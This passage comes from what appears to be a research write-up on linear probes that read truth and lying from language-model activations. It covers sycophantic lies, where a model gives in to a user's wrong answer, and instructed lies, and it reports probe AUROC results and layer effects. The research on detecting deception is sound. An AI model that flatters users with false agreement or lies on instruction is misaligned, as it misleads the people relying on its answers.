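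The result for the first set is closer to expected agreement. The log-odds in context also predict it, since the model chose the user's answer in both cases. A truth variable revised by the expert's opinion would behave similarly. A less interesting possibility is that the lies come from questions where the model had little information about the truth, since it gave in on only 8.5% of questions, and more often when it was unsure.

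In the second set, neither explanation fits on its own. The probes may mix truth with expected agreement, so that the two roughly cancel under this prompt. Literal truth seems to remain partly readable, because a probe trained on the reversed labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, or 0.72 with its sign flipped. The choice of layer may also matter, since many probes in LLaMA-2-70b-chat had begun to follow an instructed lie after about layer 23, and the probes here read layer 33 of a later model of the same size.

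Because the second set's labels are reversed, a direction that tracked literal truth would fail on it. The joint probe's direction works on every dataset, so it must track something closer to whether a claim is the honest or expected one in its setting. This matches truth in ordinary conversation but differs from it when the prompt asks for falsehoods.

Probes trained on other kinds of truth seem to detect sycophantic lies less well after a model has been trained to be an assistant. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained probes on four kinds of truth (all but the ethical) and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters, and 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in their chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar change, but only with a stronger penalty on the probes' weights. The paper suggests that this change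 might help to explain why chat models are more sycophantic, although it didn't test whether reversing the change would make them less sycophantic.
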